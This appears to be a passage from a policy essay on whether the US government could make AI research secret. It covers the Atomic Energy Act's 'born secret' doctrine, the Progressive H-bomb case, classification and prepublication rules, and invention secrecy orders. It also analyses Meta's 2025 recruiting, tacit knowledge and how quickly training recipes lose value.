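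It relied on the Atomic Energy Act. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls in the 1946 version of the Act, which created the category of Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version, which is still in force, Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the plutonium and enriched uranium they need, and on using those materials to generate energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it.

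Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, whereas most government secrets begin as ordinary information that an official later classifies. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of a Princeton undergraduate who independently discovers something about bomb design. The student may not pass it on if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, or up to life for someone who intends that result. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a judge to stop a disclosure before it happens.

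### Why the judge stopped publication

American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren distinguished that case on three grounds. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and it had no specific statute to rely on.

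Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of an equation. The point seems elementary now, but no other nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

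The magazine argued that Morland had only collected public information. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces statements by scientists who thought many competent people could have reached the same conclusions from open sources. They also pointed out that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. But Hans Bethe, who had helped design the first atomic bombs, told the court that the article described essential features of the hydrogen bomb that no public source revealed. Warren sided with Bethe. He thought Morland had needed real skill to recognise which facts mattered, so the result could be new even if many of its parts were already known.

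Warren then reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that he might contribute to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggested mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, and Warren offered it to both sides. The magazine declined, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial.

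Warren's comparison is a weak guide to other cases because it gives so little weight to how likely each harm is. A government lawyer could make the same argument about any technology that might kill everyone, including AI. Warren's case at least involved a weapon that undoubtedly existed and a statute that specifically covered it.

### How the case ended

The secret was hard to keep during the case. Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, wrote a similar article after a week in public libraries. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, said in remarks recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that the injunction prevented him from saying whether Manning was right. A researcher for the magazine's side then found a detailed weapons report that officials had mistakenly put on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Warren still kept the injunction in place.

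In late August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, three days after a federal appeals court heard arguments in Knoll's case. The government dropped the case the next day. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The magazine published Morland's article in November.

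The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether Warren was right, and neither it nor the Supreme Court has since ruled on whether the government can stop someone from publishing Restricted Data they worked out independently. Warren's decision binds no other judge. He also wrote that he would have stopped publication even without a statute, because the danger was so serious. That part of his opinion would be the most useful to a government trying to silence an AI researcher today, since no equivalent statute covers AI, but it is probably the part least likely to be upheld on appeal.

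### A researcher who never joined

A researcher who turned down a classified AI project would normally have much less to fear than Morland did. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification outside nuclear matters. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still applied in August 2026.

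Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage to national security that its disclosure would be likely to cause. One category covers scientific and technological matters related to national security, so training methods could easily qualify. But an official usually couldn't classify a start-up's own methods, even if they were better than the project's, because the government wouldn't own or control them.

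The order also says that officials must not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". But a government that had started a secret AI project would probably regard most frontier research as clearly related, which limits how much this rule helps AI researchers. The order also bars classification intended to restrain competition. However, it creates no rights that a private person can enforce in court, so the ownership and control test protects researchers better.

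They could lose that protection by accepting government money. If a contractor or grant holder produces something they believe needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A refuser who joined another company would therefore want to know which of its projects the government paid for, and a professor with a Defense Department grant would have to check the same thing.

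Prosecutors could also consider the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers information about national defence whether or not it is classified. But courts have generally required proof that the government was trying to keep the information secret. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft production, because he had gathered the information from lawful public sources. A researcher could make an even stronger argument if they had never seen the project's work and published a method developed at a private lab.

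### A researcher who joined and left

The nondisclosure agreement that people sign to join the project binds them for life, even if they resign. It requires them to check with the government if they are unsure whether something is classified, and to hand over any money they earn from an unauthorised disclosure. Those who handled intelligence secrets usually also have to submit relevant writings for review.

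The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Vietnam, left the agency in 1976 and published a critical book about the fall of Saigon. He had signed an agreement to submit his writings for review but did not submit the book. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still held, without hearing oral arguments, that Snepp had betrayed the agency's trust, and it gave the government all his profits from the book. It also suggested that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even if he had not signed the agreement.

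*Snepp* would apply awkwardly to a machine-learning researcher, who is more likely to write papers, blog posts, software and pitches to investors than a memoir. Depending on the agreement's wording, any of these might need review if it drew on the secret work. The review can take weeks or months, a serious delay in a field where researchers often publish competing results within days of each other. A start-up might reasonably hesitate to hire someone who had to ask the government before posting a paper.

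Five former officials challenged the review system as too vague and slow, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The executive order encourages people with authorised access to challenge a classification they think is wrong, but excludes documents under prepublication review from these challenges. Anyone can ask an agency to declassify particular information, but the panel that hears appeals had more than 1,200 waiting in August 2026. ISOO attributes more than half of that backlog to agencies missing their own deadlines.

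Former insiders may also find it hard to prove that a later idea is their own. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted for the Atomic Energy Commission, joined a private company, KMS, around 1969 to work on laser fusion. The commission regarded his ideas as Restricted Data and suspected that he had drawn on its secret work, which he denied. It stopped the company's research for a time, then let KMS continue at its own expense under government rules. In 1974 KMS reported fusion neutrons from fuel pellets compressed with lasers. Someone who left a classified AI project and quickly reproduced one of its methods could expect similar suspicion. A researcher who had refused to join at the start could much more easily show that they discovered the method independently.

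### Private work that a statute makes secret

Two statutes let the government restrict knowledge it never owned. One is the Atomic Energy Act, under which the Energy Department decided in 2001 that some privately developed technology was Restricted Data. The technology was that of Silex, an Australian company that enriches uranium with lasers. Silex continued the work with American partners under security rules.

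The Act could already apply to some AI systems. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled the explanation from public sources, as Morland did. They think the weights of a downloadable model might be born secret if they contain that information. The developers of a closed model could instead try to filter its answers. A court might well hesitate to treat billions of numbers as a nuclear document, and the argument wouldn't extend to ordinary training methods, because they don't concern nuclear weapons. But an AI researcher at a company with no government contracts could still, in principle, produce something born secret.

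The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but it usually takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. Defence agencies can inspect applications, and if one decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* notes that an order can be issued even when a private person or company owns the whole invention. Inventors can seek compensation, but anyone who knows of the order and deliberately discloses the invention risks up to two years in prison.

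The orders vary in severity. The Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, describes one type that mainly prevents unlawful exports, another that treats an application as classified material, and a general type for everything else. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
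|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

For fiscal 2025, a talk transcribed as *Your patent sucks* reports 6,543 secrecy orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors, though these figures do not come directly from the Patent Office. New orders have risen sharply, but not for people without government ties. The figures don't show how many orders concern AI.

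Secrecy orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, are constitutionally doubtful because they restrict the speech of people who have made no promise to the government. Aftergood (2007) reported in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* that nobody had successfully challenged one in court. Publicity sometimes works better than going to court. In 1978 the government imposed an order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then withdrew it after the university protested.

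An AI researcher can avoid most of this by not applying for a patent. Labs often keep training methods as trade secrets anyway, and academics can publish theirs. Patents matter more to a start-up that needs something to show investors. Its founders would also need government permission to apply abroad for a patent on an invention made in the United States, unless they had filed a US application at least six months earlier.

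### If the government bought or seized a lab

A takeover would probably let the government classify a lab's existing research. Executive Order 13526 doesn't define "control", but if the government bought all of a company's shares, officials could say with some confidence that the company's unpublished methods were now under government control. They could make a similar argument if the government took only the special shares that control Anthropic. An ordinary contract would let them classify much less, because it would cover work done for the government but not the rest of what the company knew.

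Employees who stayed would have to sign secrecy agreements to keep working on classified material. The position of former employees who remembered the same methods would be much less certain. The order defines information as knowledge that can be communicated, in whatever physical form, so in theory it could cover what a person remembers. But its sanctions apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grant holders, and someone who left before the purchase and now works elsewhere may be none of these.

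The company could still sue such a person over its trade secrets. The government might also argue that once it had started protecting the methods, the Espionage Act covered what the researcher remembered of them. That case would be difficult because the researcher had learned the methods lawfully, several former colleagues at rival labs might know them too, and prosecutors would have to prove that the researcher knew disclosure was unlawful. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

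The government would also have trouble telling former staff what they must not say. A detailed list of forbidden subjects would be very valuable to a competitor, but a vague warning might not be enough to support a prosecution. Officials could ask people to return, read the list in a secure room and sign an agreement, perhaps for money. Many would probably sign, just as Rotblat agreed to conceal why he was leaving Los Alamos when officials insisted. But a former employee with savings and a lawyer could refuse.

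People still employed at the takeover would have less room to negotiate. They might have to sign before receiving severance or keeping their shares, and might see newly classified results before deciding whether to stay. A researcher who already expected to refuse would therefore be safer leaving before the sale was complete. The papers the lab had already published would remain public.

### Should AI advances be born secret?

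Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by treating AI advances like nuclear weapons data. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider letting agencies classify privately produced research and punish its publication. They call the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent, and think Congress would have to pass a new law because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power on its own.

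The main argument for such a law is that a good training method is easy to copy and may be useful to anyone with enough chips. Executive Order 13526 does not cover private research, and an export control would not stop an American from publishing a method that a foreign lab could read. If an advance could help someone build a dangerous superintelligence, waiting to classify it until the government owned it might be too late. A statute would also cover everyone equally, so a lab could not avoid secrecy by refusing government contracts.

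Mark and Scher give a good historical example. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Germany's bomb project had many other problems and might have failed anyway, but withholding the measurement may have delayed it by years. The physicists did this voluntarily, in a field so small that one determined man could write to most of the important people in it.

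The National Interest (2025) offers a different lesson, using the 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act to argue for clear central rules that encourage commercial AI. Congress revised the Act partly to let private companies into nuclear energy, which the government had monopolised for eight years. Secrecy and private industry can therefore coexist, but nuclear companies entered a field that the government already controlled, whereas AI companies would give up freedoms they have now.

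The First Amendment is the most serious legal obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm, the test that two justices proposed in the Pentagon Papers case. Academic papers would have strong protection. Mark and Scher think company research might have less, although a scientific paper is not advertising just because its author works for Google. They consider model weights less likely than algorithms to count as speech. The withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's encryption case also supports treating algorithms as speech, at least when people write them to explain an idea.

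A paper on how to cut the cost of training by 20% would be a poor test case for the government. To do harm with the method, somebody would have to combine it with others, train a model on a large cluster and then misuse the model or lose control of it. Warren also accepted a long chain of events between a magazine article and a foreign hydrogen bomb, but nobody disputed what a hydrogen bomb would do. A narrow law might survive if it covered, for example, only proven methods for making a model help with biological weapons. I expect a law covering every important algorithmic advance would fail, unless an AI disaster had already changed judges' minds about the danger.

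The practical objection is that too many people already know how to train these models. In 1979 five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and the details were still hard enough to find that scientists disagreed about whether Morland had revealed anything new. Thousands of people at competing companies in several countries now know a good deal about frontier training, and Chinese labs publish papers and weights. An American statute could not erase that knowledge. Zhang and Henderson have similar doubts about nuclear information, and suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps than on the information itself.

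Enforcement could also give secrets away. When the government sued *The Progressive*, it revealed to foreign weapons designers that Morland was at least partly right. If the government ordered an AI lab to suppress one of its twenty recent papers, the lab would learn which one mattered most, and so would anyone who noticed that the paper had disappeared.

These objections are strongest for methods that are already widely known. A new result, though, may be known to only a dozen people for its first few months, and delaying its spread by that long could matter to a government that was only months ahead. Warren made much the same point about the hydrogen bomb when he wrote that time itself can be very important. But officials would have to recognise the result quickly, and its discoverers might not know it was important until they had discussed it with colleagues or tested it on a larger model.

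Current policy is much milder. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to share certain new models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order concerns finished models and does not make private research secret.

A born-secret law would take away much of what researchers gain by refusing to join. A professor who had never held a clearance might find a better training method using eight GPUs and have to send it to the government before telling her students. If officials classified it, she could lose the right to discuss her discovery, and foreign members of her group might have to stop working on it. She could avoid that by choosing a subject the law did not cover, as Rasetti did when he turned to cosmic rays, or by moving abroad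 before she discovered anything.

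## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign: how much expertise a few researchers carry, and how long it lasts

Restrictions on departing researchers matter only if those researchers know things that others can't easily work out. Meta tested this when it hired dozens of people from rival labs in the summer of 2025. It already had money, chips and thousands of engineers, but its Llama 4 models had flopped that April. By October 2026 its best model scored slightly below Anthropic's and above OpenAI's on a leading index.

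### Who came and who left

Meta began by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Around the start of July, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven recruits. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in the two months to late July. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the division's chief scientist. He had worked on ChatGPT and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering).

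The largest count comes from a leaked list of 44 members of the new division. Wccftech reports that 40% came from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale, or roughly 18, 9 and 7 people. These figures are uncertain because the list supposedly came from an anonymous employee, but they are consistent with the number of recruits whose names became public.

*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) puts some pay packages at several hundred million dollars and a few at more than a billion. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered his staff $100 million bonuses (Reuters, 2025), though one person who left OpenAI denied receiving one. Most of these figures come from rivals or unnamed sources, and the largest probably cover several years of shares.

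Meta kept recruiting after that summer. It hired five members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team, according to The Next Web (2026). Luke Metz left OpenAI for Meta in August 2026, and *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest of several leading researchers to move between rival labs.

Some early reports exaggerated how many recruits had left. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal supposedly quit TBD Lab, the team at the centre of Meta's effort, but *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that neither had started there. Some more senior recruits did leave later. Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines co-founder and reportedly one of the best-paid employees in the industry, left in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until Meta launched its new Muse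 models and assistant. One of three people whom Meta took from OpenAI's computing team in April 2026 had quit by July. Meta also cut about 600 jobs in October 2025, many of them in its older research lab, shortly before Yann LeCun left. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 2025 recruits remain.

### How Meta's models ranked

Artificial Analysis has changed the scale of its Intelligence Index several times, so scores from different dates are not comparable. Meta's position relative to its rivals is more useful.

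| Date | Model | Result on the index |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | 18 and 13 points |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Fourth place |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, in limited preview | Third, behind two Anthropic models |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon |

The April 2026 position comes from *Life After Llama*, the September one from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October scores from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

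Other evidence is less favorable. The Decoder notes that Muse Spark trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a test of AI agents doing office tasks. Kan and colleagues thought it was worse on most benchmarks than two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time. In July, Meta claimed that version 1.1 beat earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Kan and colleagues tried version 1.1 and judged it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. They did not switch any of their own work to the new version.

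In early 2026 jhallard, the former lab employee, claimed that Meta's expensive recruits had not put it back among the top American labs. This was fair at the time, because Meta had not yet released anything from the new team, but it was less fair after April and wrong by October, at least on this index. He used Meta to show how a top team differs from an expensive group of talented people who can't deliver results, but the team he was judging had spent less than a year rebuilding Meta's methods.

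### People, money or chips?

Money and chips alone had not been enough for Meta to build a strong model. Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, more than almost anyone else, yet it still produced Llama 4. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it then spent nine months rebuilding how it trains models and can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. More chips can't explain a saving in compute, so the people who designed the new methods probably deserve much of the credit. But Meta measured the saving itself and used a weak model as the baseline.

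The later improvement is harder to attribute to the recruits. Meta trained Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full at Prometheus, a very large group of data centres in Ohio, and was building four more sites of at least a gigawatt each. Kan and colleagues, whose firm sells such forecasts, expected Meta to have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Muse Wonder also uses a lot of computing to answer questions. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists its cost at the highest setting as $6.95 per index task, about fifty times that of Meta's small Muse Ember model. But Muse Ember matches a small Anthropic model at a third of the cost, so Meta has also learned to build efficient models.

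Training data is a third possible explanation. In May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write practice tasks for training models, roughly seventy times the number of people on the leaked list. Few other places could assign that many people to support star researchers.

xAI and Thinking Machines are useful comparisons. xAI has plenty of chips, but Kan and colleagues estimate that it sells $26 billion worth of computing a year to Anthropic and Google, which seem better able to use it. Thinking Machines had some of the best-known people in the field and about $2 billion, but did not build a leading general model before Meta hired away much of its founding team. Both companies had other problems, so neither is a clean test, but skilled people and large computing clusters seem to be worth much more together than separately. Without the recruits, Meta would probably have wasted its resources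 instead of using them well, and the recruits could hardly have done the same at a company with a hundredth of Meta's chips.

### How few people matter

Estimates of how many people matter in frontier AI range from about ten to several thousand, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | About ten | Google stars whose threat to leave might change a decision |
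| OpenAI's credits for o1 | More than 20 | People it listed as "foundational" to one model |
| Leaked Meta list | 44 | Members of a new lab inside a much larger company |
| jhallard | 200 | Irreplaceable researchers at an imaginary lab |
| Aschenbrenner | A few hundred | The core team of a national project |
| GPT-4 report | Nearly 300 | Everyone credited with contributing |
| Anthropic's staff, end of 2024 | About 940 | All employees, including those who do no research |
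| Gemini 2.5 report | More than 3,000 | Everyone credited with contributing |

Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, was estimating bargaining power. He first thought he might need ten hard-to-replace colleagues to influence Google's chief executive, then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Google might give in to Dean because his departure would embarrass the company, even if his colleagues could do his work.

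jhallard's 200 is not a count. He was contrasting a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that depends on 15 executives. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that a handful of people can decide whether a lab is at the frontier, and that their expertise is split among specialities such as optimisation, reinforcement learning and numerical stability. A lab might therefore depend on only two or three people in each speciality but on dozens overall.

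Author lists credit people who labelled data or kept the computers running, so they include many people a lab could replace fairly quickly. They can also omit anyone whose work the company wants to hide. DeepSeek listed only about 200 people on its V3 report, which suggests that a frontier effort doesn't need the thousands of people Google credits, though DeepSeek also benefited from methods other labs had published.

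Pay is an even worse guide to how hard someone is to replace. jhallard thinks a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. But if a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing for research, someone who cuts the computing it needs by 2% saves it $200 million a year. The lab could rationally pay that person a fortune even if a colleague would have found the same improvement a few months later.

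*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers with extraordinary influence but does not estimate its size. Its examples are about company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and staff say they helped move the company toward supporting regulation. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI still fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so this influence has limits. Executives who fear losing researchers may give way to them, but that does not show how much damage the departures would do.

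Meta's hiring suggests that a few dozen researchers can bring enough knowledge to help another company catch up without depriving their old one of it, because their colleagues know most of it too. With only a few dozen experienced hires, plus its existing staff and chips, Meta produced competitive models within about ten months and near-leading ones within sixteen. OpenAI lost more than a dozen researchers to Meta in two months and stayed at or near the front of the field. It has had plenty of practice replacing people, since The Next Web reports that it retains only 67% of its researchers, compared with 78% at DeepMind.

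The departures of researchers from Google in 2026 are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In June Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left for rival labs within days of each other, and David Silver had already gone. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, and its models already often ranked outside the top five (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). Yet in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored the same as GPT-6 Astra. Google had probably done much of the work on Argon before June, so any damage from the departures might appear only in later models. Jumper worked mainly on proteins, so his move is weak evidence about Google's ability to train language models.

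A reasonable guess, then, is that a few hundred people across all the leading labs carry the knowledge that is hardest to replace. A project could stop for months if it lost everyone who understood one essential part of training, while losing ten of these people from different teams would be a nuisance.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

A government that took over a lab could seize its code, data and records. jhallard argues that it would still miss much of the lab's most valuable property, because tacit knowledge is by definition impossible to seize and transfer. He writes that people who train large models often guess at settings under time pressure, and that sometimes an experiment works brilliantly for reasons nobody can explain.

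The sociologist Harry Collins published the classic study of such knowledge in 1974. A Canadian defence laboratory had developed a powerful gas laser called the TEA laser, and several British laboratories were trying to copy it. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that nobody had succeeded using published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built a working laser. Advice from people who knew about the laser but had not built one was not enough.

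Even the experts were unaware of some of the missing knowledge. One electrical lead had to be short, but the early builders did not realise this, so they could not have told anyone who asked. People who copied a working laser closely kept the lead short without knowing why, while those who rearranged the parts could end up with a laser that did not work.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American weapons laboratories. The designers used elaborate computer programs that simplified the physics of a bomb, so they had to judge whether to trust the predictions. New designers learned to do this over several years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and no new generation learned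 the craft, the ability to design nuclear weapons could partly disappear, even if the documents survived.

They also pointed out that countries with good information about the first bombs still took years to build their own. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and tested a close copy in 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays, though, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

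The United States later lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, including the W76, which American submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge made Fogbank until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the W76, it found that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and worked out a process, but the material it produced did not always meet the required standard.

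They eventually found that modern cleaning was removing an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the material depended on it. The government restored production in 2008, after spending an extra $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment fell at least a year behind schedule. A determined state can therefore recover lost knowledge, but this took most of a decade, even though the state's own plant had once made the material routinely.

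AI knowledge is easier to copy than the knowledge needed to build a laser or make Fogbank. Training code records many settings exactly, and a company can rerun an experiment without rebuilding the equipment. DeepSeek is a good counterexample to Collins. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid both its training method and most of its reasoning, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later without any known recruits from the o1 team. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, which might have helped. Even so, knowing that a method works may be most of what a good team needs, and a project that kept its successes secret would deny outsiders that knowledge too.

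### How quickly a recipe goes out of date

Even a complete recipe loses value as others find better ones. Researchers call the rate of improvement algorithmic efficiency growth, meaning how much less training compute a lab needs each year to reach the same level of capability. If efficiency improves g-fold each year and a researcher's recipe stays frozen for t years, then:

compute needed with the old recipe ÷ compute needed with the current one = gᵗ

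After two years, the old recipe needs 9 times as much compute if g is 3, and 36 times as much if g is 6.

| Age of recipe | g = 1.8 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| One year | 1.8 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| Two years | 3.2 times | 9 times | 36 times |
| Three years | 5.8 times | 27 times | 216 times |

Published estimates of g vary a lot. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated about 1.7 for image recognition. Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in early 2025. Later estimates based on benchmark scores are around 6, with very wide margins of error.

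The average may not apply to everyone. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with model size, and that small models had improved much more slowly. A refuser's old training recipe might therefore stay useful longer at a university than at a company training very large models.

Ordinary progress in the field probably explains a good deal of Meta's tenfold saving. About a year passed between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. If g is 3, a lab that kept pace with the field would have become three times as efficient in that year, and Meta would have caught up by a further factor of a little over three. If g is 6, Meta would have caught up by a factor of only about 1.7. The recruits may have helped Meta both keep pace and catch up.

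Competitors also improve, so a recipe is valuable only until they have something as good. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models lagged the leaders by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If weaker training methods explained that whole lag, a lab using open methods would need 1.4 to 1.9 times as much compute as the leaders with g at 3, or 1.8 to 2.8 times with g at 6. This calculation is rough because the open labs also have fewer chips. But a departing researcher's recipe could give a new employer a useful advantage for a few months and very little after that, unless it concerned something other labs had missed altogether.

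A more basic weakness of the formula is that it treats better methods as if they only saved compute. Some new methods let a model do things that the old ones could not have achieved with any affordable amount of compute. A researcher who left before reasoning models appeared could not have matched them by training an older kind of model on nine times as many chips. Most researchers who leave also keep learning by reading papers, talking to friends and running their own experiments.

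### Why judgement lasts longer

Judgement probably fades more slowly than knowledge of specific recipes, because it helps people find new ones. Suppose one in four of a researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, compared with one in eight for an average colleague. She needs half as many experiments for each improvement, on average, and she will still have that advantage next year if her instincts continue to apply, though her knowledge of last year's best settings might be useless by then.

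Shazeer's career fits this idea. He and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. The design was public, yet Google paid a very large sum to bring him back in 2024, and OpenAI still wanted him two years later. Google also got a licence to his start-up's technology, and both companies may have valued his fame, so the price doesn't measure his judgement alone. Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist, is a better example. His technical information was out of date by the time American officials let him go to China, but he could still choose problems, train engineers and run a missile programme.

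A researcher's judgement can become obsolete when the work changes. Someone with excellent instincts for training models on internet text might have poor ones for training agents through trial and error. Judgement also needs practice. The nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied learned by comparing predictions with tests, and a researcher without access to large training runs would get much less such feedback. A refuser at a university could keep a good sense of which small experiments are worth running while gradually losing their understanding of how very large models behave.

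### What a project would lose

A national project would lose little written knowledge when people left, because it would keep their code and records. The larger risk is slower improvement. If losing experienced staff cut its annual efficiency gain from threefold to 2.5-fold for two years, it would then need 1.44 times as much compute to get the same results. If the gain fell to twofold, it would need 2.25 times as much. These reductions are assumptions, but they suggest that a government with most of the country's chips could make up for moderate losses by using more compute. That would be harder if the people who left were the only ones who could make those chips work together.

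Merging the labs (form B) would give the project spare expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have specialists in the main parts of training, so a merged project could lose one lab's best person in a field and still have two others. The specialists would need time to learn each other's systems, and jhallard points out that improvements designed for one lab's models may not fit another's. Even so, a project built around a single company would be much more vulnerable to a few resignations.

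jhallard's own scenario is more pessimistic. After the government forces a lab to change its model, staff stop working late, write cautious memos and take twice as long to finish the job. Three or four important people then leave within a month, and their colleagues have to take over systems they don't fully understand. Officials can see benchmark scores and completed paperwork but not the slower pace of research, so they may not notice until the lab has fallen behind. The departures from OpenAI and Google are only partly reassuring about this, because those who stayed could still publish, trade their shares and leave later. Resentful staff at a secret site might do less good work without resigning at all.

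Secrecy could make the losses worse. Collins's physicists learned by visiting and telephoning people who had built the laser, but compartmentalisation stops colleagues from having those conversations. If a project let only three people see how one part of training worked, two resignations could force it to rediscover the method, as the Fogbank engineers had to. It could reduce that risk by giving each specialist a deputy and by letting people who refused to join advise it occasionally, as Rabi advised Los Alamos. It would have to do this early, while the people who understood the systems were still willing to talk.

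jhallard expects the government's position to improve if AI automates enough research to make labs less dependent on particular people, though he admits that nobody knows how far or how fast that will go.

### What a new employer would gain

The Meta case is encouraging for people who might refuse together. A group of thirty that included specialists in data, training, reinforcement learning and computing clusters could bring most of the knowledge a new lab would need. One famous researcher would probably bring much less, since nobody works on everything. The group would still need chips. Meta could spend tens of billions of dollars a year, while an equally good team at AMI or Mistral, with less to spend, would have to choose a narrower goal.

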